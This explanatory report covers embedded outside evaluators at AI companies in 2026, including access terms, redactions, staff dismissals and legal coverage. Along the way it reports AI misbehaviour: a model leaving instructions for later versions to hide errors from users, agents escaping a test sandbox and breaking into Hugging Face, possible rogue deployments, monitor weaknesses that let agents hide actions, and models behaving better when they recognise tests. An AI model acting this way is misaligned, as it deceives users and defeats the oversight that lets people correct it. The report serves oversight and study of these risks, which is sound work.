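Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment. The Act excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A developer could argue that a model helping to build its successor falls under this exception. Pistillo finds a stronger argument for coverage in Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act. If a company builds its model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as already on the market under the recital. Internal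 agents usually work inside such systems, because they need tools and access to the company's computers.

The European Commission's non-binding guidance takes a middle position. It counts internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. Using a model to answer customers' complaints would probably count, but it is much less certain that using one in California to design the next model would, unless staff in Europe use the system or its results.

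The Code of Practice covers part of the gap. Its duty to track and report serious incidents applies throughout a model's life, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The report that signatories submit before release must describe how they have used the model, including any use in developing other models. But if a signatory never releases the model, that report may never be due.

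### The smallest useful set of records

A small office could answer most of a leader's questions from the first three records below, without seeing every log. It would need the fourth to check whether the companies' answers were accurate. Outside evaluators got some access of this kind in 2026, but none of the reporting duties described above gives a government office all four records.

| Leader's question | Record | Timing |
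|---|---|---|
| What are companies training? | Register of large runs, with chips, dates, expected FLOP and FLOP used so far | Before each run, then monthly |
| What are they using themselves? | Models and checkpoints in internal use, with start dates, permissions, number of copies and latest test results | Within days of first use or a change in permissions |
| What has gone wrong? | Incidents and near misses, including those the company contained | Within 72 hours |
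| Are these answers accurate? | Original training and agent logs, from a sample that the office chooses | At any time, without notice |

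## Outside evaluators placed inside AI companies, 2026

In 2026 a few private organisations gained some access to AI companies' training logs or unreleased models by sending their own staff into the companies. The new reporting laws do not give governments regular access to either. METR, the non-profit that measures models' time horizons, placed six people at Anthropic in October. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The companies negotiated the terms with each evaluator, and no law required them to grant access.

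### Why evaluators asked to work inside

OpenAI had already supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 outside groups examined subjects such as hacking and deception. But TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that companies usually brought in outsiders close to the public launch, after post-training, the last phase of training.

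In September 2026 Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies deception by AI models, argued that tests of a final checkpoint miss risks that arise earlier. If hiding a mistake earns the same reward during reinforcement learning as avoiding it, a model may learn to hide mistakes, and by the end of training it may do this well enough to pass the tests. OpenAI had published an example in which GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its later versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. With the intermediate checkpoints and the record of rewards, evaluators can look for when such behaviour began and what encouraged it, which they cannot do with only the finished model.

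Training records also help evaluators interpret a good result. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another group that tests AI models, pointed out that a model may do well on a shutdown-resistance test because its developer trained it for that test. Evaluators can find out only from the training data and logs. In May Apollo Research (2026) had also asked for "white-box" access, which lets evaluators examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers, because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them.

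A developer's own staff could do this work, and Apollo Research concedes that they know their training runs better than outsiders can, but it gives two reasons for using outsiders. First, detecting "scheming", a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, is a specialised skill that does little to sell a product, so one organisation can develop it and serve several companies. Second, an outsider can read sensitive material and publish only a conclusion, which makes a company's claims more credible without exposing its methods. Apollo acknowledges that sharing the expertise works only if several companies let outsiders in. If the evaluator publishes only a conclusion, the public has to trust it, so the evaluator's independence matters a great deal.

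### METR's assessment of four companies

METR had already tried assessing whole companies instead of single models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers). The companies also supplied private information about how their staff used and monitored the models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which confidential facts METR could reveal. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need their approval.

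METR investigated whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anybody's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months. The assessment did not depend on a product launch, so METR could repeat it at intervals. In a June progress report, METR (2026) called this approach much more promising than studying a single model at its release.

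METR was unusually frank about the exercise's limits. A company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its information. Four stayed, but readers cannot know whether a fifth joined and left, and a company with bad results would have had the most reason to leave. METR noted redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also wrote that its need for good relations with the companies had made it slower to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor very relevant.

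Despite these relations, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report. In a review published on 8 May, METR found that the part of the report on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the answers were weak evidence about overall risk because of the sample size and the wording and coarseness of the questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before AI could do all the work itself.

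### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A check on the day of release could not have prevented this, because it happened during OpenAI's own testing. Release tests can reveal that a model tends to exceed its instructions, but they do not cover how well a company isolates its experiments.

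TecnoAndroid reports that many safety researchers, including Apollo's, believe permanent outside observers could have prevented the break-in. Such observers might have noticed a weakness in the isolation beforehand, but only if they were looking at that particular test. They would then have had to persuade OpenAI to change it, because embedded evaluators cannot order a company to stop a test.

Afterwards OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, examine its records. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, the investigation was planned for two days but grew to six, over three visits. The researchers noticed gaps in the transcripts of the agents' activity, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set only on the last visit, so a single visit would have left them with the incomplete set.

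METR and Redwood praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings. They edited the report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI, but said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, it left out nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their drafting.

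From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood piloted a longer stay at OpenAI to test the system that monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each group sent one researcher. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide many of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. The researchers had no right to disclose OpenAI's redactions on their own.

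### The September pledges and control over publication

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that he also called for outside evaluators inside the leading companies and named METR as a suitable one. He wanted them to be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". The same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators and give them "employee-like access". Days later OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". The White House Accord, signed that month, also promised independent evaluation.

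Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff might take trade secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded in one company from working in another at the same time. One of the two people said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

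Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood had not had even the right to disclose whether major redactions had been made.

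The companies' replies and the anonymous accounts conflict less than they appear to. If a report's findings rest mainly on confidential facts, a company that can redact those facts has considerable control over the report. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three employees

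Around the beginning of October, during these talks, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the case. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes the competing accounts.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it had fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had done wrong or when. In a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was that he had warned that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

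Balesni wrote that OpenAI said he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that the company suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, and he denied leaking it. Wang said that OpenAI had cited her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It said all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that their conduct went beyond dealings with an outside evaluator. On 9 October its research leaders described a "significant breach of trust" that the three had not mentioned in their open letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The leaders gave no details but agreed with the letter's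 request that OpenAI keep working with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company may have good reasons to keep a personnel case private, and it cannot let each employee decide which of its secrets to share. But in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz expected the dismissals to make the remaining staff more cautious whatever the truth was. An employee who does not know what Korbak did wrong cannot tell which conversations with METR are safe. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators would remove some of this uncertainty.

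### Anthropic's terms of 15 October

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to CNA, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on similar risks.

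CNA reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the model's internal design) remain off limits to evaluators. UA.News reports instead that Anthropic may remove such material from METR's reports. The difference matters because evaluators can still take into account information they have seen but may not publish.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR finds about the company's risks, incidents or practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can tell readers that it disagrees with a redaction, and why, without revealing the redacted text, which puts some pressure on Anthropic to keep its redactions reasonable. As far as the published accounts show, no third party can read the redacted text and settle the disagreement.

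Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval; evaluator can dispute redactions publicly | None announced |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review. Starting new evaluators with less access and weaker rights lets Anthropic find out whether it can trust them with secrets, but it also gives them a reason to please the company they are assessing.

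### METR's proposed terms and the companies' secrets

On 14 October METR proposed that all developers allow private interviews with their staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and access limits, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR and Redwood lacked some of these conditions in their summer pilot at OpenAI.

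The companies' worries about theft are reasonable, since a method that makes training cheaper could be very valuable to a competitor. METR (2026) says it protects confidential information with strong login checks, restrictions on which programs its computers can run, and a rule that researchers may see records only from models they have permission to study.

These measures do less to stop an evaluator from remembering a useful idea and repeating it elsewhere. But AI companies already take this risk with their own researchers, who often move to competitors. Employers generally cannot forbid such moves under California law.

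Barring evaluators from working at two companies at once would reduce the risk, but it would weaken Apollo's case for outside specialists, which depends partly on their using what they learn at one company to examine another. METR also needed access to several companies to assess the whole industry. A waiting period between companies would be a milder rule, though a small organisation might struggle to keep its specialists busy in the meantime.

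Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, pointed out that evaluators need to keep some test questions secret from the developer. A company that knew the questions could train its model to answer them, and the result would mean little. Having an evaluator work on a company laptop with a company escort protects the company's secrets but may reveal what the evaluator will test for next.

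### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI announced what it called the first phase of its embedded assessments on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, evaluators can get checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI gave each organisation its own subject:

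- Apollo is to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. It sets its own priorities within that run. The two organisations also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
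- Transluce is to look for gaps in the tests of alignment, whether models do what people intend, that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire is to study the internal workings of models and help OpenAI find faults during training runs.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers all four evaluators good choices but thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. A possible sale to the company it is assessing is a conflict of interest, though the refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

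Apollo published the most detailed terms. It will send six people to OpenAI for four months to examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that rigorous tests do not provoke such subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
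|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Authorised employees only |
| Material the company can withhold | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Material it cannot technically provide, or that raises security or intellectual property concerns |
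| Publication | No veto over findings; METR can dispute redactions | Independent conclusions; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |

OpenAI agreed not to withhold or redact information merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses the authorised employees, but Apollo can suggest candidates.

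Apollo also cannot publish a claim on an employee's word alone. If an engineer says that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo must find independent proof, perhaps in the logs, or get OpenAI to confirm the statement formally before publishing it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip or honest mistakes, but it also means that Apollo depends most on OpenAI's cooperation when no log exists.

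### Whether OpenAI met its pledge

Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

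OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects relationships with embedded evaluators to deepen. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and can use a set procedure to get statements from the company about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

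The critics are right that this is not employee-like access, since an OpenAI employee can normally talk to a colleague without asking the company first. But Apollo may not need the whole company's messages to answer its four questions, and access to checkpoints and training rewards is a large improvement on testing only a finished model. The restrictions on conversations are more worrying because they make it harder for evaluators to hear about problems nobody thought to include in the agreement. They also discourage employees from raising such problems privately, especially after the October dismissals.

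Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but noted that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord, not to Altman's stronger pledge. The accord requires an outside assessment but not employee-like access, so OpenAI could comply with it without fulfilling Altman's pledge.

### METR's findings about Anthropic

METR published findings on 5 November after about 11 weeks of working with Anthropic's internal data and researchers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that this project began well before the embedding arrangement and was separate from it. But the access was similar enough to show what evaluators inside a company can find.

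METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. One source of evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

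METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that AI help with the research accounted for about 80 per cent of it. The company's staff reported much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a company does not speed up as much as its individual staff do.

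Outsiders could not have done this analysis, because it used scores from three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. Including these newer models made METR's estimate of research acceleration higher than the 1.7 times that Anthropic had reported in its document on the Haiku 5.5 model. METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

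The index behind METR's finding measures tasks that software can mark easily, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but was not confident about this. Its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the project, which is a good reason to distrust conclusions from a visit of a few days.

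The redactions make these weaknesses harder to assess. METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence it considered most useful for its conclusions. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material included the analysis of possible obstacles. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying.

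His argument is plausible because the method for speeding up research is part of the danger. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had an interest in how the report made it look. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without publishing the method, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated some of the pollution auditors' measurements.

METR could publish an inconvenient estimate, but Anthropic did not have to act on the report. Anthropic would also decide whether it had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it already had. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood against that policy.

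### Staff numbers, choice of evaluator and payment

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, said of METR's team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he objected to Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners because large banks are examined by bigger teams with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. With employee-level access, the six also receive as many documents as an employee does, and they have to design their own tests.

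A rough calculation supports him. If each of the six read 40 agent logs every working day for 80 days, the team would read 19,200 logs and have no time for other work. If one log in 10,000 contained serious misconduct, a random sample of that size would have an 85 per cent chance of including at least one case. If the rate were one in 100,000, the chance would be about 17 per cent.

Software that picks out suspicious logs would help the evaluators greatly, but they would then depend on the company's monitor unless they built their own. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood found ways for agents to avoid OpenAI's monitor. A small team can still examine a few important questions well, as METR did with Anthropic's research.

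The companies choose their evaluators. Assigning evaluators at random, as in Gujarat, would be harder here, partly because an evaluator needs time to learn a company's systems. Making payment independent of the result is easier. METR accepts no compensation for this work and is funded by donations, though companies have given it access and tokens, in effect free use of their models.

Refusing fees removes only some of the pressure on METR, because it cannot do this work without the companies' permission. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

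Faculty, the AI business that Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, has a more ordinary commercial conflict. It belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed a business group to bring Claude to large companies, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use the model. A damaging report by Faculty could therefore hurt a product that Accenture helps to sell.

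Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical because people had to be able to trust what evaluators reported. On 15 October Anthropic said that its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. The conflict would matter more if Faculty later received the same access and rights as METR. A partnership like Accenture's would also test how broadly Illinois interprets its rule against auditors with a financial interest in the developer.

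### Continuity of access and the route to a government

Apollo's four months at OpenAI may not cover a whole training run and the internal use that follows. A company that disliked a report could also let the agreement lapse, whereas a nuclear plant cannot refuse its next resident inspector. Evaluators know this when they write, and METR's worry about discouraging future invitations had already affected the Hugging Face report, even though OpenAI had not threatened to end METR's access.

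The published terms provide for embedded evaluators to report to the company and the public, but not to send unredacted findings to government bodies such as the Super Intelligence Force, the Commerce Department's testing centre or the UK AI Security Institute. An official who wanted to know why METR thought Anthropic's research had accelerated would have to ask Anthropic for the missing evidence. A bank examiner, by contrast, reports confidential findings directly to an agency that can act on them.

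Companies could close this gap by letting evaluators give the full report to one of the government testing institutes, which already handle confidential information about unreleased models. A company would probably be more candid if the report went to an institute rather than the Federal Trade Commission, but the institute would have to persuade another agency to act.
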